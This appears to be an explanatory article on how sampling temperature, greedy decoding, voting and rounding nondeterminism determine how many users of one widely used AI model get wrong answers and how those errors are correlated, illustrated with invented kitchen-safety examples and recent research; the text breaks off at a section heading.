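# Same mistake for everyone or random mistakes for some: sameness and chance when one AI model answers millions of people

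## What does it mean for one model to answer millions of people?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models. A company trains a model once and then runs identical copies for its customers, so every copy has the same errors. How many customers see an error depends on how the software picks one answer from the likely ones.

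Suppose a million people ask the same model whether cooked rice that stood on the counter overnight is safe to eat, and want a yes or a no. The right answer is no, because bacteria in the rice can leave a toxin that survives reheating. Suppose also that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" a probability of 0.30 (the numbers are invented). If the software always picks the likelier answer, all million people read "yes". If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 700,000 read "yes" and about 300,000 read "no". Chance alone decides who gets which answer, so two neighbours who ask about the same rice in the same words can get opposite advice. If the model had instead given "no" the probability of 0.70, always picking the likelier answer would have misled nobody, while picking at random would have misled about 300,000 people.

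The largest AI assistants have far more than a million users. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in early November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from one billion two months before, according to Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. The company repeated that figure at a press briefing on December 2 and added that more than 100 million people pay for a subscription, according to Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026). In July, OpenAI had reported more than a billion active users, but CTV News noted that this figure covered all the company's AI products, including its programming tool Codex. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late October that the Gemini app had reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure is monthly and rose by 350 million in a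 year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Because a monthly total includes people who open the app only once a month, and most weekly totals would miss them, the Gemini and ChatGPT figures are not directly comparable.

None of these totals measures how many people put the same question to the same model, because each product runs several models under one name and people word their questions differently. But if one ChatGPT user in a thousand asked about the rice in a given week, that would be 1.2 million people. Fry told his interviewer that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, a figure Schwartz found surprising because Google reports record search volume. Fry also said that questions about health and finance, where errors matter, were a big part of the growth.

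### From a prompt to an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short pieces: a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary holds many thousands of them. Given a prompt (the user's question plus whatever other text the software places around it), the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means a likelier next token. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so the software converts them into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

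$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $p_i$ is its resulting probability. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose, and it divides every score before the exponential is taken. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and makes the probabilities more even. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were after training.

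To see the size of the effect, treat "yes" and "no" as single tokens and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

$$\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{no}}} = e^{(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})/T} = \left(\frac{0.70}{0.30}\right)^{1/T}$$

At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the ratio of 2.33 becomes 5.44 and the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.85. At temperature 2 the exponent is 0.5, so the same ratio of 2.33 falls to 1.53 and the probability of "yes" drops to about 0.60.

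| Temperature | Probability of "yes" (wrong) | Probability of "no" (right) | People in a million who read "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | about 845,000 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | about 700,000 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | about 604,000 |

Temperature never changes which answer is more likely. As it rises, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" approach one half each, but "yes" stays ahead. If the model favours a wrong answer, a higher temperature can therefore make the mistake less common, but it can't make the right answer more likely than the wrong one. A low temperature, unlike a temperature of zero, still leaves some randomness. At 0.1, about 200 people in the million would read "no".

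In sampling, the software draws each next token at random according to the probabilities. A random number generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and in the rice example at temperature 1, any number below 0.70 gives "yes". In greedy decoding, the software takes the most likely next token at every step. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats a setting of 0 as greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should give the same answer each time, but small rounding differences between computations can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

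Real answers are hundreds of tokens long. The software appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes fresh scores for the longer text, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities at each step. An early random choice constrains everything after it. Once the model has produced the word "Yes", later tokens tend to fit with it, so the reader gets a full paragraph supporting that answer about the rice.

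The "most likely answer" is also harder to define when answers are longer. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.60 or "No" with probability 0.40. Two equally likely explanations can follow "Yes", so each complete "yes" text has a probability of 0.30. After "No", one explanation has a probability of 0.90, so that complete text has a probability of 0.36. The most likely text therefore says "no", but greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and never reaches it, and most users who get sampled answers also read "yes". The person with the rice cares about the content, whatever the wording, so it is more useful to consider the modal answer, which is the answer a model gives most often to a question when different wordings of the same content are counted together. Here the modal answer is "yes", with a probability of 0.60.

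### Noise and bias

Noise is variation between answers to the same question that can't be explained by anything about the question or the person asking. For example, it is noise when two people type the same words in the same circumstances and get different answers, but not when the model answers someone differently because they mentioned being pregnant. Systematic error, or bias, is the error that remains after averaging over many answers. Bias here has its statistical meaning, which includes a consistent tendency to overestimate cooking times as well as prejudice against a group.

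For answers that are numbers, the two add up exactly. If $X$ is the model's answer and $t$ the true value, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-t)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[X]-t\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

The left side is the average squared error, the first term on the right is the bias squared, and the second is the noise. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100, and one model always answers 110 while another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, so they get the same score on a test that reports only this number. The effect on users is different, because everyone who asks the first model gets an answer that is 10 too high, while the second model's errors go in both directions and would cancel if users pooled their answers.

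The rice answer contains both bias and noise. If "yes" is scored as 1 and the correct "no" as 0, the average squared error at temperature 1 is 0.70, of which 0.49 is bias and 0.21 is noise. Greedy decoding removes the noise but raises the bias term to 1, so the answers become more consistent and less accurate.

### One model or several

When many people rely on one system, the usual word for it is "monoculture", a term from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm. The paper traces the farming comparison through computer security, where it is common, to credit scoring, where the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued that lenders' methods had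 converged and then failed together when the economy worsened.

A shared model can do harm even in ordinary conditions. The farming analogy is misleading here because it suggests that everyone enjoys the better crop until an unusual event, such as a new pest or a recession. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring without any such shock, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. The rice error needs no shock either, since the model puts 0.70 on "yes" from the day of its release.

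Companies often share only part of a system, such as a data set or a base model that each then adapts. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) therefore widened the definition of algorithmic monoculture to cover systems built in similar ways. One of its examples is the software American colleges use to manage enrolment, a market with between five and ten prominent vendors whose methods look similar. In this wider sense, algorithmic monoculture means that many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that share parts such as training data. In a polyculture, different people or institutions rely on different models.

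The market for AI assistants is hard to classify as a monoculture or a polyculture. ChatGPT and Gemini are rival products with different models, which looks like polyculture. But each has about a billion users, and the wider definition would count the pair as a monoculture if their makers trained them on much of the same text. How often the models err on the same questions matters most to users, and it can be measured.

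Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that monoculture need not be deterministic and polyculture need not be random. They also warn against settling the question by a quick analogy with agriculture, and on the whole they think critics have overstated the case against monoculture. The rice example supports their first point. One model with sampling misleads about 700,000 people in a million. If ten different models, all decoding greedily, each serve 100,000 people and seven of them favour "yes", 700,000 people are again misled. With the ten fixed models, a person's answer depends on which product they choose and stays the same if they ask again, whereas the single sampled model makes a new random draw each time.

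### Many askers, many judges

Most research on monoculture concerns situations like that of a job applicant whose résumé goes to many employers that all use the same screening software, which is different from the situation with the rice. Bommasani and colleagues cite the vendor HireVue, which in 2021 counted 700 companies as customers, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. If every employer ran one deterministic system with the same criteria, each applicant would get an interview everywhere or nowhere. The paper calls the harm outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get the bad outcome from every decision-maker they meet. It describes the all-or-nothing case as stylized, since vendors may customize their tools for each client and employers may weigh other information.

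When many people ask one model, each person typically receives one answer, so a shared error is spread across them. When many institutions use the same model to judge one person, that person can face the same error repeatedly. Randomness can help in the second case, because one interview may be all an applicant needs. Suppose a screening tool rejects a qualified applicant with probability 0.70, and ten employers each make an independent draw. The chance that all ten reject the applicant is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If they instead share a deterministic tool that leans towards rejection, all ten reject the applicant. Repetition doesn't help the person with the rice in this way. Someone who asked ten times would almost certainly see both answers, usually with "yes" in the majority, and would still not know whether to eat it.

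Hiring also differs from advice because interviews are limited. Giving one applicant a place by random draw may take it from another, whereas a correct answer about rice takes nothing from the next person who asks. Arguments about hiring that depend on a fixed number of jobs therefore don't carry over to advice without further work, and neither does the reassuring 3%.

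## Does randomness change how many people get a wrong answer, or only who gets it?

When the software draws answers at random, who gets a wrong answer depends on chance, and usually more people get one than when the software always takes the likeliest answer. An invented example shows where the extra mistakes come from. A million people ask one model three kitchen questions: whether opened milk has to go in the fridge, whether they should rinse raw chicken and, as before, whether the overnight rice is safe to eat. Each question has one right answer and one wrong answer, both one token long.

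| Question | Probability of the right answer | People wrong under greedy decoding | People wrong under sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.9 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Chicken | 0.6 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Rice | 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |
| Total | | 1.0 million | 1.2 million |

With sampling, 300,000 of the people who ask about rice get the right answer instead of the wrong one they would have got from greedy decoding. But 500,000 people who ask about milk or chicken get a wrong answer instead of the right one, so the number of people with a wrong answer rises by 200,000.

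Under greedy decoding, everyone gets one wrong answer. Under sampling, about 162,000 people get all three answers right, 504,000 get one wrong, 306,000 get two wrong and 28,000 get all three wrong. Sampling therefore gives some people fewer wrong answers than greedy decoding would, and others more. Whether this is fairer than giving everyone one wrong answer is an ethical question that can't be answered from the totals.

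### Why the likeliest answer usually wins

With other numbers the totals could have come out the other way. There is a general result for calibrated models, which are models whose probabilities match how often they are right: of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.6, 60% are correct. Suppose the model gives answer $a$ the probability $p(a)$, and the software picks that answer with some weight $w(a)$, where the weights add up to one. The expected accuracy is

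$$A = \sum_a w(a)\,p(a)$$

This is a weighted average of the probabilities, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no way of drawing answers, at any temperature, can be more accurate than always giving the most likely one. Greedy decoding puts all the weight on that answer, so its accuracy is $\max_a p(a)$. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the probabilities as weights, so its accuracy is $\sum_a p(a)^2$. For a 0.6/0.4 split, greedy decoding is right 60% of the time, and sampling at temperature 1 is right $0.36 + 0.16 = 52\%$ of the time.

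Sampling loses no accuracy when the model is certain or when all the possible answers are equally likely. With two possible answers, the loss is largest at a 0.75/0.25 split, where it is 12.5 percentage points. With many possible answers, the loss can approach 25 points when one answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rest is spread across many unlikely answers.

Greedy decoding can win without calibration too. Take yes-or-no questions on which the model gives its top answer a probability of $q$, and suppose that answer is actually right a fraction $a$ of the time. Greedy accuracy is $a$. Sampling is right with probability $aq + (1-a)(1-q)$, and subtracting gives

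$$A_{\text{greedy}} - A_{\text{sampling}} = (1-q)(2a-1)$$

Greedy decoding produces fewer wrong answers than sampling whenever the top answer is right more than half the time, however far the model's probabilities are from its actual accuracy. Sampling produces fewer only where the top answer is usually wrong. If the right answers to the chicken and rice questions both had a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding would produce 2.0 million wrong answers and sampling 1.3 million.

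Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, proved a version of this for any number of answers. Greedy decoding is the best choice if the average probability lead of the model's top answer is larger than the model's calibration errors. They then compared it with several kinds of sampling on questions about images, using three small open models. On a test about reading charts, one model scored 83.1% with greedy decoding, 76.1% with plain sampling at temperature 1 and 48.3% at temperature 2. Greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the run-to-run variation in 24 of 27 comparisons. It lost only once, by about one point, on an older model whose top answers were poorly calibrated. The gap was smaller on a text-only test, where greedy decoding scored 73.2% and plain sampling scored 71.2%.

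The errors that sampling added were often large. Among 177 chart questions that greedy decoding answered correctly and sampling got wrong, only 2.5% of the sampled answers were near misses. In one case, sampling turned 2.6 into 26,000. The size of these errors is a further drawback of sampling unlikely outputs, and a count of right and wrong answers doesn't measure it.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured language models' calibration by drawing 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. After the further training that turns them into assistants, they were often poorly calibrated, typically because they had become overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026)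 found the same pattern across six pairs of models, where instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%.

By the formula above, overconfidence makes the choice between greedy decoding and sampling matter less, because as $q$ approaches 1, nearly every draw gives the top answer, right or wrong. Underconfidence makes the choice matter more. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models write out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but led by only a small margin, so single draws were wrong on many problems that the most common answer got right.

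All of this assumes that greedy decoding finds the most likely answer, but it may not when the answer is many tokens long. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) drew about 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures, from four models. At temperature zero, a model got each question either always right or always wrong. As the temperature rose, the success rate typically either fell steadily or climbed from zero to a single peak and then fell. Some of the questions that greedy decoding always got wrong were easy, because a little randomness moved the model off the wrong path and most draws then succeeded. A low temperature beats greedy decoding on these questions because it recovers the most likely answer.

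The most likely answer is the best choice only if all mistakes are equally bad. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, explaining that choosing the most likely answer minimizes expected loss when the loss depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 70% chance that some leftovers are safe, and that eating bad food is ten times as bad as throwing out good food. Saying "safe" then has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ and saying "unsafe" has an expected loss of 0.7, so "unsafe" is the better advice although it is less likely to be true. For a single asker, a random draw can't do better than the best fixed answer, because its expected loss is a weighted average of the fixed answers' expected losses.

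### How many people go wrong at once

Two systems can have the same average error rate and still differ in how the errors bunch. Pick one of the three kitchen questions at random, let $N$ people ask it, and count how many get a wrong answer. If $p$ is the average error rate and $r$ the correlation between two users' errors, the variance of that count is

$$\mathrm{Var} = N\,p(1-p)\,\left[1 + (N-1)\,r\right]$$

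The formula comes from adding up the variance of each person's error, $p(1-p)$, and the covariance of each ordered pair of errors, $r\,p(1-p)$. There are $N$ people but $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs, so for large $N$ the covariances make up most of the total.

The correlation comes entirely from differences between questions. Once the question is known, two sampled answers are independent draws, but two people who both ask about rice are both likely to be wrong. If $e$ is the error rate on a question, then

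$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{p(1-p)}$$

Under sampling, the three error rates are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.4 and their variance is 0.06, so $r = 0.06/0.24 = 0.25$. Two users are both wrong 22% of the time, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. Under greedy decoding, the error rates are 0, 0 and 1, so whenever one user is wrong, all of them are, and $r = 1$.

For a million users, the standard deviation of the number misled is about 471,000 under greedy decoding and 245,000 under sampling. If users' errors were independent ($r = 0$, with the same 40% error rate), it would be about 490. Even a correlation of 0.001 would raise it to about 15,500. In this example, sampling roughly halves the standard deviation but leaves it hundreds of times larger than it would be if errors were independent. Nearly all of the remaining variation comes from which question people ask.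 Among the million who ask about rice, the number misled will almost certainly be within 1,500 of 700,000, so chance determines who is misled but hardly affects how many.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's repeated draws on the same question are independent, using hard science and mathematics questions. They used some runs to estimate how often each answer came up for a question, then simulated independent draws at those frequencies. They compared the agreement among the simulated draws with the agreement in other runs that had settled on a wrong answer. For five open-weight models, which anyone can download, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, it reproduced 81–93% on multiple-choice science and 59–78% on competition mathematics.

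The GPT-4.1 data came from Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, in which 53 participants each wrote their own prompts. This could explain the gap, since a different wording can shift the whole pattern of answers, but Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the data were collected. Users of an assistant also word their questions differently. The formula still holds for them, but $r$ has to cover differences between wordings as well as between questions.

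### Asking again

A person who doubts an answer can ask again. On the rice question, three sampled answers in a row are all wrong with probability $0.7^3 = 0.34$, so about two people in three would see the right answer at least once. Under greedy decoding three tries all give the same wrong answer. The temperature moves the model between these cases:

| Setting | Wrong answers out of 3 million | Error correlation | Chance that three tries at the rice question all fail |
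|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 million | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.16 million | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Temperature 1 | 1.20 million | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Temperature 2 | 1.30 million | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Seeing the right answer once helps only if the person can recognise it. Programmers often can, because they can run the code, so researchers measure success on coding tasks as the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. The person with the rice has no such test, so if the second answer differs from the first, they mainly learn that the model is unreliable on this question.

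The gain from repeated tries also depends on the hardest questions much more than an average error rate suggests. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the chance that all $k$ tries fail as $\mathbb{E}[(1-s)^k]$, where $s$ is the chance of success on one try and the average is over questions. For the kitchen questions, the chance that all ten tries fail is about 0.9%. Using the average error rate instead would give $0.4^{10}$, or 0.01%, which is about ninety times too low. Almost all of the remaining failures are on the rice question.

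The decline slows further when questions vary in difficulty. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of questions still unsolved after $k$ tries would be $1/(k+1)$, so it would take 99 tries to get down to 1%. Failure falls exponentially with $k$ on each question, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average across questions falls only as a power of $k$ whenever enough of them have success rates close to zero.

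Shared blind spots are the extreme case, questions on which nearly every draw is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 answers per question at temperature 0.5 from nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They counted the questions on which all 15 answers matched the greedy answer and that answer was wrong. Scattered errors were much rarer in the larger models, but the number of these fully consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. Fifteen wrong draws can't show that a model always gets a question wrong, because a model that is right one time in ten would still give 15 wrong answers in a row about a fifth of the time.

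### Taking a vote

The software can also draw several answers itself and return the most common one, a method researchers call self-consistency. With 11 draws, the chance of a right answer on the chicken question rises from 0.6 to about 0.75, and a right answer on the milk question becomes almost certain. On the rice question, the chance falls from 0.3 to about 0.08. Voting reduces randomness by favoring the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

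Across the three questions, a vote over 11 draws leaves 1.17 million wrong answers, hardly fewer than the 1.2 million from single draws, but raises the error correlation from 0.25 to about 0.64. With more draws, the results approach those of greedy decoding, which gives 1.0 million wrong answers, all on the question about rice. The number of wrong answers doesn't fall steadily as draws are added, since a vote over three draws leaves 1.16 million, slightly fewer than a vote over 11.

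Chen, Davis and colleagues explained this kind of reversal in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024). Extra draws help on questions where the right answer is the most likely one and hurt on all the others. On a test that mixes both kinds of question, the score can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as the number of draws grows. They observed both patterns with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

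On hard tests, voting can lower accuracy on more questions than it raises. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that voting had helped, even though it gave more people wrong answers on most questions.

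The right answer is often among the draws that lose the vote. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined five-draw votes by small models in which a wrong answer had displaced a right one. The wrong answer won with two votes or fewer in 80–90% of these cases, and the right answer was among the five draws but lost in 42–67%. Further checking can rescue some of these right answers, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one (*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, 2026).

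An answer can be wrong even when the model gives it in a large majority of tries. In Ding's data, when GPT-4.1 answered a science question 50 times and at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which affects both how many errors they make and how similar those errors are. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares two models with reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. But the share of questions on which fewer than half the sampled answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Across many users, this means that fewer questions get mostly wrong answers, but the users who are misled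 on those questions are more likely to get the same wrong answer.

### Errors that a fresh start can't remove

Everything so far concerns draws from one finished model. A related question, about training, is whether several institutions that each train a model on the same data to judge the same people can avoid all failing the same person. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied the chance that all $k$ models are wrong about one individual, which they call the conjunctive error.

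Chance enters training through which examples end up in the data and through the random seed, a number that sets the training procedure's random choices. Cohen and colleagues picture a grid for one person, such as a qualified loan applicant. Each row is a seed, each column is a data set that could have been collected, and each cell records whether the resulting model judges the applicant correctly. The institutions share one data set, so they are all in the same column. Retraining with new seeds helps if the wrong cells fill whole rows, because most columns then contain plenty of right cells. But if the wrong cells fill whole columns, then with an unlucky data set, almost every seed produces a model that misjudges the applicant.

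Their positive result covers errors that run along rows. It requires the training procedure to be replicable, meaning that with a fixed seed it gives the same verdict on a person for nearly any data set from the same source. Let $\rho$ be the chance that two data sets lead to different verdicts, and $q$ the chance that a single training run gets this person wrong, with $q$ below one half. Then for at least a fraction $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of data sets,

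$$\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ models wrong}] \le \left(2q + \sqrt{\rho}\right)^k$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the bound is $0.3^k$, which is 2.7% for three models and about six in a million for ten. Requiring stability produces variety because, if the data hardly affect the verdict, the seed must decide it, and each institution can draw its own seed. However, replicable training needs much more data. When only a few models are involved, collecting separate data for each is more efficient, according to the paper.

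Training with new random seeds doesn't fix errors that all $k$ models make on the same person. Suppose one qualified applicant in 10,000 belongs to a group with an unusual work history, and the shared data set has 10,000 examples. The chance that it contains nobody from the group is about 37%. If it contains nobody, none of the models has any evidence about these applicants, and all $k$ may reject the same qualified person. The models can't avoid this by accepting unfamiliar people at random, because each model can accept only a few of them and stay accurate overall.

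To reduce the chance of a joint failure to $\gamma$, the institutions must multiply their data by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$. Here they need about 46,000 examples for a 1% chance of missing the group and 69,000 for 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no training method avoids this increase.

These theorems are about training runs and yes-or-no classifiers, and the paper leaves text-generating models to future work. A finished language model corresponds to a single cell of the grid, with its data and seed both fixed. Drawing an answer from it adds a third source of chance, which the grid doesn't include. If the model gets a question wrong with probability $e$, then $k$ independent draws are all wrong with probability exactly $e^k$. This doesn't require replicability or an error rate below one half. That is why three tries at the rice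 question help, even though the theorem guarantees nothing at an error rate of 0.7.

The distinction between the two kinds of error still applies, but an error caused by chance in training is fixed for someone using the finished model. An error from an unlucky seed is as permanent as one from missing data, since asking again changes neither. An inequality from an appendix on models that share a pretrained base applies here. Sharing the base never lowers the chance that all the models fail together, and raises it whenever the error rate depends on the base. Suppose training was equally likely to produce a model that gets some question wrong 10% of the time or one that gets it wrong 70% of the time. Three answers from whichever model the company trained would all be wrong with probability 0.17 on average. If three separately trained models gave one answer each, all three would be wrong with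 probability $0.4^3$, or 0.06, because the average error rate is 40%.

A higher temperature can't add missing information either. At most, it makes the answers to a yes-or-no question almost as random as a coin toss, and then nearly half the people who asked about milk would leave it out of the fridge.

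## How much do one model's answers differ from user to user?

People who ask the same AI assistant the same question often get noticeably different answers. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions that call for a list to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search. In July 2026, they asked each assistant every question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for a total of 60,000 responses. Two answers from the same assistant to the same question had a different first item 32% of the time overall, and 28% of the time for ChatGPT alone.

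The stability of answers varied widely around the average, depending on the question. In about a quarter of the combinations of question, assistant and country, every answer put the same item first. The individual question accounted for about two thirds of the differences in stability, while topic, assistant and country together accounted for less than 5%. Questions with objective answers were more stable than questions of taste. Whether two people using the same assistant get the same answer therefore depends much more on what they ask than on which of the three assistants they use.

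The researchers used the websites without logging in, so no stored history about a user affected the answers. They could not tell which part of the system caused the variation. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the possible causes by where they enter the system: the random draw of tokens, the arithmetic on the provider's machines, the text the software places around the question, and outside sources such as live web pages.

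### Random draws and their seeds

Sampling is the only source of variation that providers add on purpose. The random number generator turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the draws repeat exactly if the seed, the model, the text and the arithmetic all stay the same. Two users get independent draws only if their requests use different random numbers.

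The seed therefore matters as much as the temperature for how a mistake spreads. Suppose a provider kept the temperature at 1 but used the same seed for everyone who asked about the overnight rice in the same words. There would be a 70% chance that all million people read "yes" and a 30% chance that nobody did. The expected number of people with the wrong answer would still be 700,000, but any two users would be right or wrong together, as under greedy decoding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that can already do this. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has a mode in which the same input and seed always give the same sample, even at temperatures above zero.

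Programmers who build on a commercial model often can't switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments: seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each reached through two routes. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero. The four Google deployments accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model, ran at zero. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0 for both models to reflect what consumers get by default. Most of the answers people read are probably produced with sampling on.

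### Why temperature zero may still not repeat

Even greedy decoding can give two people different texts because of rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In an extreme example from a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

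Willison (2025) quotes a September 2025 post by Horace He on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. According to the quoted passages, the same prompt can produce different answers at temperature zero mainly because the load on the server changes. Many people had instead assumed that the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order and so add the numbers up differently each time. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the chip's software splits its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which changes how the partial sums round. The calculation repeats exactly for a given batch size, but users can't see or control how many other people are using the server at the same moment. In He's test, one prompt repeated at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. After he made the sums independent of the batch,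 it produced only one.

Rounding changes the chosen token only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. Let $g$ be the difference between their scores and $\delta$ the change in that difference due to rounding. The choice flips if $g + \delta < 0$. If these two tokens are the only serious candidates, the probability of the leading one at temperature 1 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p)$$

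The derivative is largest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when the model is nearly certain. This fits the measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), where rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. These small shifts also change sampled answers, because a random number just below the old boundary may be just above the new one.

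Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a very small Qwen model on the same texts both one at a time and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 (0.19%) changed. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the two leading scores differed by less than 0.05, which corresponds to a split of about 51 to 49 between the two tokens.

At a rate of 0.19% per token, about 61% of 500-token answers would contain at least one change if the changes were independent. After the first change, the two texts can diverge. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the texts differed between the two batch sizes. They then trained the model to widen the gap between its two highest scores, which cut the share to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

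Models that write long chains of reasoning are especially sensitive to differences in hardware and batch size. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. With the commonly used 16-bit number format, more than 90% of the model's answers to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere between the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, which are more precise, 2.2% differed. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another.

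Accuracy varied much less than the text did. On that problem set, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was about one percentage point. It reached 9 points on a competition test, but that test has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by more than 3 points.

If the answer began with "yes" or "no", the person with the rice would hardly notice these rounding differences under greedy decoding. A 0.70/0.30 split corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, about ten times the largest rounding change that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found in their first test. All million people would still read "yes", though the explanations after it might differ. Rounding could give them different answers only if the model reasoned first and an early near-tie changed the rest of its reasoning.

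Providers can remove the rounding differences, but this slows generation. When LMSYS did so, it got the same output in all 50 trials of each test prompt, compared with as many as 18 different outputs without the fix, but generation took about 34% longer on average.

Suzuki made a similar comparison with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, with eight senders submitting requests at once. With the fix, all 350 outputs exactly matched those from requests sent one at a time. Without it, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the model's verdict changed on 5. The run took 18% longer with the fix.

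### What surrounds the question

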